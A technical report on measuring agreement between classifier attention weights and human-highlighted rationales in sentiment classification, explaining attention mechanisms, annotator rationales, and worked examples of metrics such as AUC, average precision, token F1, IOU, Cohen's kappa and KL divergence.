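# Agreement between model attention and human rationales in sentiment classification

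## Attention weights, human highlights and the question of agreement

Sentiment classification is the task of determining whether a text expresses a favorable or an unfavorable opinion. Many programs that do this contain an attention mechanism, which gives every word a numerical weight used in computing the label. People who classify the same text can highlight the words that led to their decision. Researchers check whether the words with high weights are the ones people highlighted, but they disagree about what a match would prove.

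Studies usually use reviews because the star ratings can serve as labels, with no need for further annotation. For instance, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020), in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, counted Yelp reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and dropped three-star reviews as unclear. The task is harder than counting positive and negative words. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* that "good" can appear in a one-star review because the writer liked one thing and hated the rest, or because the phrase was "not good".

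### How a recurrent classifier produces its weights

The kind of attention discussed here began in machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word. For each word of the translation, their network computed a new weighted average of those vectors. They also printed the weights as a grid to show which source words had counted toward each translated word, so researchers have treated attention as an explanation since the mechanism was introduced.

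A review classifier outputs only a label, so it needs only one set of attention weights. For a review of n words, the computation is as follows.

A recurrent network processes the words in order. At word i it combines a vector for that word with its own previous state and produces a new vector, the hidden state hᵢ. The attention mechanism then gives each hidden state a score:

sᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

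Here W is a matrix and b and v are vectors, all of them set during training. Yang and colleagues describe v as something like a fixed query for the informative word: the better a transformed hidden state lines up with v, the higher its score. This scoring function, a small neural network, is what people mean by additive attention. A function called softmax next turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to one:

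αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The list α₁, …, αₙ is the attention vector. Its weights determine how much each hidden state contributes to a single summary of the review, the context vector c, and a final layer converts c into a probability p for each label:

c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

p = softmax(U c + d)

If the words in the review "The pasta was delicious" have attention scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3, softmax gives them weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, so the hidden state at "delicious" makes up about four fifths of the summary. Because the weights add up to one, a word can gain weight only if others lose it.

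Training adjusts all of these parameters together so that the predicted labels match the true ones. The standard setup doesn't specify which words should receive weight, which makes a comparison with people interesting. The learned weights can look very sensible. Yang and colleagues applied attention first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences within each review, and found high weights on words such as "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". In one favorable review, a sentence about not even liking scallops got little weight. The weights on "good" also varied with context, clustering near zero in one-star reviews and rising with the rating, while those on "bad" showed the opposite pattern.

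The same experiments also give a reason for caution. Yang and colleagues trained a version that averaged all hidden states, giving every word the same weight. On their review datasets, it scored only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points below the version with attention (67.0 against 68.2 percent on Yelp reviews from 2013, with five possible ratings). Attention helped on every one of these datasets, but a network can evidently do most of the classification in its hidden states, before any attention weights are applied.

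### What a weight is a weight on

In a one-directional network, the hidden state hᵢ depends only on word i and the words before it. In "not good", for example, the hidden state at "good" also depends on "not". The last hidden state depends on the whole review, so a one-directional classifier could in principle put most of its attention weight near the end and still use a telling word at the beginning.

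A bidirectional network runs a second pass from the last word to the first and joins the two states at each position:

hᵢ = [fᵢ ; gᵢ]

where fᵢ comes from the forward pass and gᵢ from the backward pass. Each hidden state now draws on the words on both sides. Bahdanau and colleagues expected it to concentrate on the immediate neighborhood of word i, because recurrent networks represent recent input better than distant input. That expectation is what licenses people to read αᵢ as the weight on word i. Strictly it is the weight on a blend of words centered on word i, and how good the shorthand is depends on how tight the blend is. The design is still in use: *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) puts the same kind of attention layer on top of a bidirectional recurrent network, for hate speech rather than sentiment.

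Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, make the shorthand much harder to defend. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced them, dropped recurrence and ran eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head produces a matrix of weights, and *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that each row is a separate distribution over all positions in the text. Transformers also stack layers of these heads, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes how each layer takes the output of the layer below as its input. Above the bottom layer, the attention weights therefore apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

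For a review of 200 words, a recurrent classifier yields 200 attention weights. A transformer with six layers of eight heads yields 48 matrices of 40,000 weights each, nearly two million in total. The heads differ in what they pick up, early layers tend to favor nearby words, and researchers can remove many heads with little loss of performance, according to the survey in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026). Because a transformer has no single attention vector to compare with a person's highlights, researchers have to choose a head or a way of combining heads, and that choice can affect the measured agreement.

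### How people produce a rationale

The use of human highlights goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They wanted to train better classifiers from fewer labeled examples, and were not trying to explain the classifiers' predictions. They asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases in film reviews that gave the strongest reasons to see the film or not to see it, and called these highlights rationales. One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, marking an average of 8.55 passages per review.

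To teach a classifier with the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review, each with one highlighted passage deleted. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that in this case adds up a learned weight w for every word present. For a positive review x and a copy x′ they added the requirement

w · x − w · x′ ≥ μ

The classifier should be more confident about the full review than about the copy by a margin μ, with some slack for noisy cases. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent. People's highlights evidently carry information that is hard to learn from the labels alone.

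In two further experiments, Zaidan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on altered reviews. Deleting all the highlighted passages made the classifier significantly worse, and keeping only those passages made it worse still. So the text that a person leaves unmarked also contains usable evidence, and a model that puts attention weight there is not necessarily making a mistake.

The instructions also matter, because annotators interpreted them very differently. They were asked to mark enough to support the label convincingly, but they did not have to find everything and could skim the plot summary. On a shared set of 100 reviews, four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 highlights per review. Of the passages marked by the annotator who highlighted least, 70 percent overlapped with something a more thorough colleague had marked, while 42 percent of that colleague's passages overlapped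 with the first annotator's. At least three quarters of each annotator's highlights overlapped with someone else's, although even a single shared word counted as overlap. Occasionally two annotators used the same words to support opposite labels. One highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as grounds for a positive label, and another marked part of that sentence in support of a negative one. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) went on to treat highlighting as a partly random process that differs between annotators, which seems about right.

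To compare human highlights with attention weights, researchers write the highlights as a vector, with a 1 for each word the annotator highlighted and a 0 for each of the others. For the four-word review above, an annotator who marks only "delicious" produces (0, 0, 0, 1), and one who marks "pasta was delicious" produces (0, 1, 1, 1). In the rest of this report, "human rationale" means this vector, which records one person's choices about one text.

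A human rationale differs in form from an attention vector, which gives every word a weight and always sums to one. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) converted rationales to this form by spreading a total weight of one evenly over the highlighted words, so that the second annotator's rationale would become (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With or without this conversion, some information is missing. The annotator could not show that "delicious" mattered more than "was", and a zero can mean either that the word was irrelevant or that the annotator had already marked enough.

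### The first comparison on reviews

*Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification* (Pappas and Popescu-Belis, 2016) was the first paper to compare human and machine attention on reviews. It compared attention to whole sentences instead of words. The study used 100 audiobook reviews containing 1,662 sentences. Each review had star ratings for the story, the narrator's performance and the book overall. At least four judges scored how well each sentence explained a given rating, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very well".

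The model had learned from 50,000 other reviews, labeled only with star ratings. It weighted sentences by scoring each one against a learned vector and applying softmax. On *HATDOC*, the dataset's web page, Pappas and Popescu-Belis compare the model to a neural network with one layer of attention. They checked how often its weight for a sentence, converted to the five-point scale, exactly matched the judges' majority answer. On the sentences where the judges' answers were most reliable, it matched more than 60 percent of the time for performance, 33 percent for story and 26 percent for the overall rating, where random guessing would give 20 percent. Those sentences made up at most 12 percent of the total for any of the three ratings.

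In another test, Pappas and Popescu-Belis replaced a randomly chosen judge's answer with the model's and measured whether the answers for that sentence became more scattered. For story and overall rating, the model's answers fitted in about as well as a qualified judge's. For performance they did not, because the judges agreed with one another too closely for the model to match them. This slightly weakens their conclusion that the weights capture the explanatory value of sentences much as people do, because the model passed the test on the ratings where the judges were least consistent and the test was therefore easiest to pass.

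### What agreement could show

Researchers judge explanations by two standards, and the dispute over attention is mostly about how they relate.

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes agreement with human rationales as a common proxy for it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's prediction. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they use tests such as erasing the words with the most weight and checking whether the prediction changes.

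An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations to produce similar ones for a model's decisions. Its output may well be convincing, but nothing guarantees that it has any connection with how the model reached those decisions.

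There are three views of agreement based on this distinction. One is that attention is a good explanation when it resembles human highlighting, because explanations are for people. Pappas and Popescu-Belis took this view in a follow-up paper, *Explicit Document Modeling through Weighted Multiple-Instance Learning*, where they offered the sentence weights as an explanation of the rating and noted that the weights came close to human estimates. *Learning to Explain* (2026) makes a stronger claim, treating alignment with human rationales as the more principled test for high-stakes uses. Part of its argument is that the alternative, erasing words, works poorly because it leaves unnatural text that the model was not trained on, and because a network can often compensate for a missing word in other ways.

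Jacovi and Goldberg hold that an explanation's resemblance to human highlights is no evidence of how the model decides. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. If a classifier labels a glowing review negative, for example, a faithful explanation has to identify the words that caused the error, and a sensible reader would probably never highlight those words. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who consults a program's forecast of reoffending and mistakes a convincing explanation for the actual basis of the forecast.

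The remaining view is that there is no single human rationale for a model to match. The highlights from the four annotators of the film reviews suggest this, as does the warning by Sen and colleagues that one person's highlights should rarely serve as the truth. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which studies hate speech rather than sentiment, accounts for disagreement by replacing binary labels with graded values that record how far the annotators agreed on each word. This view is compatible with either of the others. If it is correct, though, a low score against one person's highlights may reflect that person's habits as much as the model's, and the score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the annotators disagreed.

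## Scoring one attention vector against one human rationale

There are several ways to measure how well an attention vector agrees with a human rationale, and they can give quite different scores to the same review. An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a classifier labels "The food was great but the service was painfully slow" as negative, and an annotator gives the same label and highlights "service", "painfully" and "slow":

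| | The | food | was | great | but | the | service | was | painfully | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Human rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The main disagreement is over "great", which has the second-highest weight although the annotator did not highlight it. In the formulas below, αᵢ is the attention weight of word i, and rᵢ is its entry in the human rationale. The annotator highlighted m = 3 of the review's n = 10 words.

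### Comparing the order of the words

Sen and colleagues scored each of their Yelp reviews with a measure called AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word has more attention than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, with ties counting half:

AUC = (pairs won + ½ · pairs tied) / (m · (n − m))

The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. "Slow" outranks all seven unhighlighted words, while "painfully" and "service" each outrank six and rank below "great". The AUC is therefore 19/21, or 0.905. A perfect ordering scores 1, and random weights average 0.5.

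The name stands for "area under the curve" and comes from an equivalent calculation, which *Learning to Explain* uses as its definition. The curve plots the share of highlighted words with weights above a threshold against the share of unhighlighted words above it, as the threshold moves down through the weights. The score is the area under this curve.

AUC depends only on how the weights rank the words, not on how large the weights are. If the classifier spread its attention almost evenly, with every weight between 0.097 and 0.106, but ranked the words in the same order, the AUC would still be 0.905. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, describe the same behavior when AUC is used to score models that predict where people look in a picture. They note that a model scores well if it puts high values in the right places,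 and that low values in the wrong places barely reduce its score.

Text length also affects the AUC. If we add 90 words to the review that the annotator does not highlight and that get less attention than any highlighted word, the AUC rises to 0.993. "Painfully" and "service" still get less attention than "great", but each now ranks above 90 more words. Some of the increase is arguably deserved, because the classifier ranks the irrelevant words below the highlighted ones. But a score so close to 1 makes it easy to miss that "great", which the annotator did not highlight, gets the second-most attention.

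AUC also penalizes models that select words outright instead of weighting them. If the classifier reported only its top three words, "slow", "great" and "painfully", as a list of ones and zeros, many pairs would become ties and the AUC would drop from 0.905 to 0.762. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favors attention over such a model. The same thing happens when researchers use AUC to compare two annotators, since both lists consist of ones and zeros. This affects the human ceiling, the agreement between annotators to which the model's score is compared.

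Average precision also uses only the order of the words, but it puts more emphasis on the top of the list. Precision is the share of selected words that the annotator highlighted, and recall is the share of highlighted words that the selection includes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, gives the formula as

average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall of the k words with the most attention. Only highlighted words contribute, because recall doesn't change at the others. "Slow" comes first, with a precision of 1. "Painfully" comes third, when two of the three words so far are highlighted, and "service" comes fourth, when three of four are. The average of 1, 2/3 and 3/4 is 0.806.

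If "great" and "slow" swapped weights, average precision would fall to 0.639, but AUC would fall only to 0.857. The 90 extra words would not change average precision. Average precision is therefore the better choice if the goal is to assess the few words that a reader of the explanation would notice first.

Its drawback is that the score for guessing varies from text to text. In a long text, random weights score roughly the share of words that the annotator highlighted. In a short text they score higher, averaging 0.45 in the example. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, measured this baseline. Random weights averaged 0.259 on film reviews but only 0.014 on long reports of medical trials. Attention's score of 0.417 on the film reviews is therefore a more modest result than the same score would be on the medical reports.

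### Rank correlation

Rank correlation compares the complete order of two lists. It replaces each value by its rank, gives tied values their average rank, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

ρ = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of one set × standard deviation of the other)

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) compared human and model attention to images by rank. They showed people a blurred picture with a question about it and asked them to sharpen the regions they needed to answer. People could sharpen a region by degrees, so each picture yielded a graded human map. Das and colleagues reduced the human and model maps to 14 by 14 grids and ranked the cells of each. They preferred ranks because the softmax temperature setting can make attention weights more peaked or more even without changing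 their order.

The best model tested by Das and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, compared with 0.62 between one person and another. A generic map of what catches the eye, which ignored the question asked about the picture, had a higher correlation than the models, 0.50. Much of that agreement arose because both the generic map and the human maps emphasized the center of the picture. After Das and colleagues removed the human maps that leaned toward the center, the correlation fell to −0.06 for the generic map and 0.11 for the best model. An agreement score alone cannot show whether a match comes from the content or from a bias shared by the model and the people.

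Rank correlation is less suitable for highlighted words. Its value in the example is 0.65. With these tied weights, it could not exceed 0.81 even if the three highlighted words had the highest weights, because seven zeros and three ones cannot match a ranking with many distinct levels. It also adds nothing to AUC here, because the two measures depend on the same pairwise comparisons when one of the lists contains only ones and zeros. The score also depends on how ties are handled. Das and colleagues broke ties in the human maps by adding a tiny amount of random noise, which would lower the average score in the example from 0.65 to 0.52.

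### Turning weights into a selection

Another approach is to take the k words with the most attention and compare them with the words the annotator highlighted. With k = 3, the classifier's words are "slow", "great" and "painfully", and the annotator highlighted two of them.

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Both are 2/3 in the example, so F1 is 0.667. Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of words that both selected by the number that either selected:

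IOU = |both| / |either|

Here IOU is 2/4, or 0.5. F1 always equals 2 · IOU / (1 + IOU), so the two measures always rank selections for a single text in the same order. IOU is lower than F1 for partial matches.

Neither measure allows for luck. If an annotator highlights six of ten words and a model picks six at random, F1 will average 0.6. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

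where pₒ is the share of words on which the two selections agree, including words that neither selected, and pₑ is the share expected if each side had chosen the same number of words at random. The annotator and the classifier agree on 8 of the 10 words. By chance they would both select a given word with probability 0.3 × 0.3 and both skip it with probability 0.7 × 0.7, a total of 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22/0.42, or 0.524. It is 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse.

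Brandl and Eberle (2024) chose kappa over F1 for this reason in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They point out that F1 has a higher baseline when the share of selected words is closer to one half, which makes it awkward for comparing datasets where people highlight different shares of the text. In long texts with few highlights, kappa's correction for chance hardly matters. With the 90 extra words, for example, kappa would be 0.656 and F1 would still be 0.667.

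All three measures discard a lot of information. They give the classifier no credit for ranking "service" fourth, and they penalize it as much for selecting "great" as they would have for selecting "but". *Disagreeing Rationales* adds that they treat words with equivalent meanings as mismatches.

### The choice of k

The scores also depend heavily on where the cut-off falls:

| k | Word added | Token F1 | IOU | Kappa |
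|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 2 | great | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 3 | painfully | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | service | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 | food | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Between k = 2 and k = 4, F1 more than doubles, although the attention vector is the same throughout.

One option is to set k to the number of words the annotator highlighted in that text. Sen and colleagues did this when they compared which kinds of words, such as adjectives and nouns, people and models select. This avoids penalizing the model when the rationale is long, but it also gives the model part of the answer, since nobody would know the right number for a new review.

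The alternative is to set k from an average over the dataset. *Learning to Explain* selects three words from every sentence in SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues also use the average length of human rationales, but to test faithfulness rather than agreement. A fixed k limits the score whenever an annotator highlights more or fewer words than average. If someone highlights only "slow", a model that must select three words cannot get an F1 above 0.5, however good its weights are. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, reduce the problem by setting k to the length of each sentence times the average share of words that annotators highlight. For SST-2 this share is about 30 percent, which would again give three words for the example.

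A study can also avoid committing to one value of k. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) reports both an F1 averaged over 19 different selections and an F1 for a selection that matches the annotated length. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) set k to the number of peaks, meaning words that score higher than both neighbors and above the sentence average. In the example, this would select "great" and, if the last word of a text can count as a peak, "slow". It would exclude "painfully" because the word next to it scores higher. Kamp and colleagues concede that the method favors isolated words, whereas people tend to highlight phrases.

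Their experiments, on language inference rather than sentiment, show that k can affect how explanation methods compare as well as their scores. Methods that alter the input and measure how the prediction changes came closer to human highlights at small k. Methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, needed larger k to do comparably well. A researcher who tried only one cut-off could easily mistake the gap at that cut-off for a general difference in quality.

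*Learning to Explain* trains a small network to convert a transformer's attention patterns into highlights. On SST-2, the network reaches a token F1 of 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the best existing method, but some of this gap probably comes from their different cut-offs. The existing methods had to select three words per sentence, while the network could select any word that scored above 0.5. With a recall of 0.660 and a precision of 0.285, the network selected about 2.3 times as many words as the annotators had highlighted, compared with about 0.8 times as many for the best existing method. The network also had the highest AUC on SST-2, so it did order the words better.

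### Two meanings of IOU-F1

DeYoung and colleagues proposed three measures of agreement with human rationales, and many later papers have adopted them. One is the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision calculates, for models that weight every word. The other two are token F1 and IOU-F1, for models that select words.

The original IOU-F1 compares spans, meaning unbroken runs of words. A span the model selected counts as a match if its IOU with some human span is above 0.5, and the matches are used to calculate precision, recall and F1. The annotator in the example highlighted two spans, "service" and "painfully slow". With k = 3, the classifier selected "great" and "painfully slow". Only "painfully slow" matches, which is one of the two spans on each side, so precision, recall and IOU-F1 are all 0.5.

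Jakobsen and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which computes a single IOU for all the selected words in a text, scores the text 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and averages over texts. The example has an IOU of exactly 0.5, so it scores 1. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* takes the best IOU for each predicted span and again averages over 19 selections. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) keeps span matching, with a threshold of 0.5.

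The definitions can give opposite scores. Suppose the annotator had marked "service was painfully slow" as one four-word span, and the classifier had selected its own top four words. Token F1 would be 0.75. The original IOU-F1 would be 0, because the classifier skipped "was", which split the phrase into two pieces, and neither piece covers more than half of the human span. The version in Jakobsen and colleagues would be 1, since the overall IOU is 0.6. IOU-F1 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define it the same way.

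Even between token F1 and the original IOU-F1, one score can rise while the other falls on real reviews. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words and then classifies the text from those words alone. On film reviews, training it on human highlights raised IOU-F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285. The training evidently helped the model find whole passages but made it slightly worse at finding individual words.

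### Using the size of the weights

None of the measures so far can distinguish a classifier that puts most of its attention on a few words from one that spreads it almost evenly. The simplest measure that can is attention mass, the total weight on the highlighted words:

mass = Σ rᵢ αᵢ

In the example, the attention mass is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55. Equal weights on all ten words would give 0.30, and the nearly even weights described earlier would give 0.31. Attention mass is easy to interpret, but it ignores how the weight is distributed among the highlighted words. A classifier that put all of its attention on "slow" would get the maximum score of 1, even though it gave no weight to "service" or "painfully".

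Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is sensitive to this. It measures how far one distribution is from another, so the rationale first needs the equal shares that Zhong and colleagues used. Each of the three highlighted words then has a human weight of 1/3, and

KL = Σ (1/m) · ln( (1/m) / αᵢ )

where the sum runs over the highlighted words only. The terms for "service", "painfully" and "slow" are 1.20, 0.80 and 0.11 before averaging, so the divergence is 0.70 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Zero would be a perfect match, and higher values are worse.

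About 0.60 of this number is −ln(0.55), the penalty for attention to unhighlighted words. The remaining 0.10 is a penalty for giving "slow" more attention than "service". It isn't clear that the second penalty is justified, since the equal shares come from the conversion and not from the annotator.

KL divergence rises sharply when a highlighted word gets almost no attention. If nearly all the weight of "service" moves to "slow", leaving "service" with 0.001, attention mass stays at 0.55 but the divergence triples to 2.14. AUC also falls, to 0.619, but lowering the weight of "service" further doesn't change it, because "service" already ranks last. At a weight of 0.0001, the divergence reaches 2.91. At exactly zero it would be infinite, so in practice researchers add a tiny constant. The divergence would also be infinite for every softmax classifier if it were measured from attention to rationale,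 because softmax always gives some weight to unhighlighted words, which have none in the rationale.

Eye-movement data show how much this severity can distort a comparison. Bylinskii and colleagues tested how well a map of one person's gaze predicts where people look in general. Its AUC was 0.80, far better than the 0.50 of a map with equal values everywhere. But under KL divergence, where lower is better, it scored 6.19 and the uniform map scored 2.09. One person's map has near-zero values over large parts of a picture, and KL divergence penalizes these heavily if other people looked there. An attention vector concentrated on a few words would be penalized in the same way when compared with the rationale of an annotator who highlights whole sentences.

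### Why not measure the distance?

Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, might seem the obvious choice:

distance = √ Σ (rᵢ − αᵢ)²

But the two vectors are on different scales. The rationale adds up to 3 and the attention vector to 1, so they could not be equal even if all the attention fell on the words the annotator highlighted. The distance in the example is 1.45, and the smallest possible distance, with a third of the attention on each highlighted word, is 1.15. If the annotator had highlighted only "slow", equal weights on all ten words would give a distance of 0.95. Uniform attention would then appear closer to the rationale than the best possible attention does in the example, only because the annotator highlighted fewer words.

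Dividing the rationale by 3 puts both vectors on the same scale, but the distance then penalizes a classifier for focusing on one relevant word. A classifier with all of its attention on "slow" would be 0.82 away from the rationale, while one with equal weights everywhere would be only 0.48 away. Because the differences are squared, one large departure from the even human weights adds more to the distance than many small amounts of attention on irrelevant words.

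Sen and colleagues reject Euclidean distance for other reasons. They argue that highlights also carry information about grammar, such as a preference for adjectives, and vary from person to person. AUC solves neither problem, and Sen and colleagues use separate measures for the kinds of words selected. But AUC does avoid the mismatch of scale, because it never subtracts an attention weight from a highlight.

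### What counts as a word

These calculations all assume that the model and the annotator divide the text into the same units. Transformers usually split less common words into pieces and give each piece its own attention weight. If a model split "painfully" into "pain", "ful" and "ly" and gave each piece a weight of 0.05, researchers would have to decide how to combine the three weights into one for the whole word.

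*Learning to Explain* gives a word the highest score among its pieces. Here "painfully" would get 0.05, below "food", and the AUC would fall from 0.905 to 0.833. Adding up the pieces would restore the original 0.15 and leave the AUC unchanged. A sum also keeps the total weight at one, which attention mass and KL divergence require, though it tends to favor words with many pieces. Jakobsen and colleagues likewise convert the models' output to match the words their annotators saw.

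Punctuation and formatting can have a larger effect. Brandl and Eberle found that in large language models, methods that compute an importance score for each token tend to emphasize structural and formatting tokens, which annotators have little reason to highlight. Suppose the example ended with a period that took 40 percent of the attention, and the other weights shrank in proportion. Attention mass would fall from 0.55 to 0.33, AUC to 0.792 and token F1 at k = 3 to 0.333. Removing the period and rescaling the remaining weights would restore the original scores. This is reasonable for finding out which words a model weights most, but it hides that much of the attention was on punctuation.

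Annotators also introduce noise when they highlight phrases. If the rationale includes the "was" in "service was painfully slow", AUC drops to 0.792 because the attention weight on "was" is almost zero. The annotator probably included it only because it fell between the words they meant to highlight.

### Choosing a measure

For a single review, AUC is a sensible default because it needs no cut-off and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Reporting attention mass alongside it would show when a classifier ranks the rationale words highest but gives all words nearly equal weight. The other measures are useful for more specific questions.

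| Question | Measure | Score in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do highlighted words outrank the others? | AUC | 0.905 | Ignores the size of the weights |
| Are the top-ranked words the highlighted ones? | Average precision | 0.806 | Score for guessing varies with the text |
| Does the full ranking match a graded human ranking? | Rank correlation | 0.65 | Ties keep it below 1 for simple highlights |
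| Would the model highlight the same words? | Token F1 or IOU | 0.667 or 0.5 | Depends on k and includes lucky matches |
| Is that overlap better than chance? | Cohen's kappa | 0.524 | Depends on k |
| Would the model highlight the same passages? | IOU-F1, original version | 0.5 | One skipped word can break a match |
| How much attention falls on highlighted words? | Attention mass | 0.55 | One highlighted word can supply all of it |
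| Does every highlighted word get a share? | KL divergence | 0.70 nats (0 is best) | A single near-zero weight can dominate |

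## Averaging over a dataset and reading the result

An AUC of 0.905 on one review says little about a classifier in general, so researchers average over a dataset. Sen and colleagues call their average behavioral similarity. They compute the AUC between the attention vector and the human rationale separately for each of the N reviews, then take the mean:

behavioral similarity = (AUC₁ + … + AUC_N) / N

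Every review counts equally, whatever its length.

Very different sets of reviews can have the same mean AUC. Three reviews with AUCs of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.29 average 0.73, and so do three reviews that each score 0.73. In the first set, attention closely matches the annotator's marks on two reviews but does worse than chance on the third, where it tends to give more weight to unmarked words than to marked ones. The third review is worth reading, because the classifier may have misjudged it or the annotator may have made an odd choice. In the second set, attention is mediocre on every review. Reporting the share of reviews with AUCs below 0.5 alongside the mean would distinguish the two cases.

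The mean also depends on which texts go into it. Brandl and Eberle score only texts that the model classified correctly, and so does *Learning to Explain*. Jakobsen and colleagues kept only the texts on which all six of their annotator groups chose the same label, which left 152 of 263 sentences from SST-2. Such filtering is reasonable, since people who disagree about the label are bound to highlight different words. But these filters remove unclear texts and classification errors, and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that a faithful explanation should look least like human highlights when the model is wrong. The mean over the remaining texts probably overstates agreement on ordinary reviews.

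### Pooling all the words

The alternative is to pool the words of all the reviews and compute a single AUC, as *Learning to Explain* does. However, softmax makes the weights add up to one within each review, so the same weight can be relatively high in a long review and low in a short one. In the ten-word restaurant review, the annotator highlighted "service", which had a weight of 0.10. In "The pasta was delicious", the word "pasta" had a weight of 0.11 but was not part of the rationale. A pooled AUC penalizes the classifier for giving "pasta" the higher weight, even though the classifier ranked the words of each review separately.

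The effect can be much larger. Suppose a dataset has ten reviews of ten words and one review of 200 words:

- In each short review, the one highlighted word has a weight of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each.
- In the long review, ten highlighted words have 0.03 each and the other 190 share the remaining 0.70, about 0.004 each.

In each of the eleven reviews, attention ranks every highlighted word above every unhighlighted word, so behavioral similarity is 1. But when the words from all the reviews are pooled, the ten highlighted words of the long review rank below all 90 unhighlighted words of the short ones. Attention therefore misorders 900 of the 5,600 pairs of highlighted and unhighlighted words, and the pooled AUC is 0.839.

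*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which studies how language models reason, splits a pooled AUC into two parts:

pooled AUC = λ · AUC within + (1 − λ) · AUC between

For reviews, λ is the share of pairs in which both words come from the same review. It is 0.36 in the example, where the AUC is 1 within reviews and 0.75 between them. In larger datasets it is much smaller. If N reviews have the same length and the same number of highlighted words, λ is 1/N, so with a few hundred reviews, more than 99 percent of the pairs contain words from different reviews.

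Pooling makes sense if one threshold has to work for every review, as in a program that highlights any word above a fixed weight. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) notes that a pooled AUC is appropriate when a common score ranks examples across groups, and that rescaling the scores separately in each group can change the pooled order. Softmax rescales scores this way because it divides each review's scores by a different total. Multiplying every weight by the number of words in its review would bring the pooled AUC in the example back to 1, but this would not always work so well.

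This makes the trained network's AUC lead on SST-2 in *Learning to Explain* harder to interpret. The network gives each word a score between 0 and 1 with no constraint on the total, whereas raw attention weights must sum to 1 within a sentence. Some of the network's lead over attention could therefore come from scoring words on a more consistent scale across sentences rather than from ranking them better within each sentence.

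The same choice applies to F1. Jakobsen and colleagues average the F1 of each text, while *Learning to Explain* totals the correct and incorrect selections over all texts and computes one F1 from them. Suppose a model selects only the one highlighted word in a short review, then selects ten words in a long review and matches two of the ten highlighted there. The average F1 is 0.60, but the F1 from the totals is 0.27, because the second method gives more weight to reviews with long rationales. Papers should state which method they use. In recommender systems, where the choice is between pooling users and averaging over them, *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that different software libraries gave values of 0.283, 0.688 and 0.858 for nominally the same measure.

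### Reviews that have no score

The AUC formula divides by m · (n − m), the number of highlighted words times the number of unhighlighted ones, so AUC is undefined when an annotator highlights every word or none. An annotator might reasonably highlight every word of a review that reads "Loved it" and none of a neutral review. Jakobsen and colleagues discarded neutral texts because it is unclear what a rationale for them would be.

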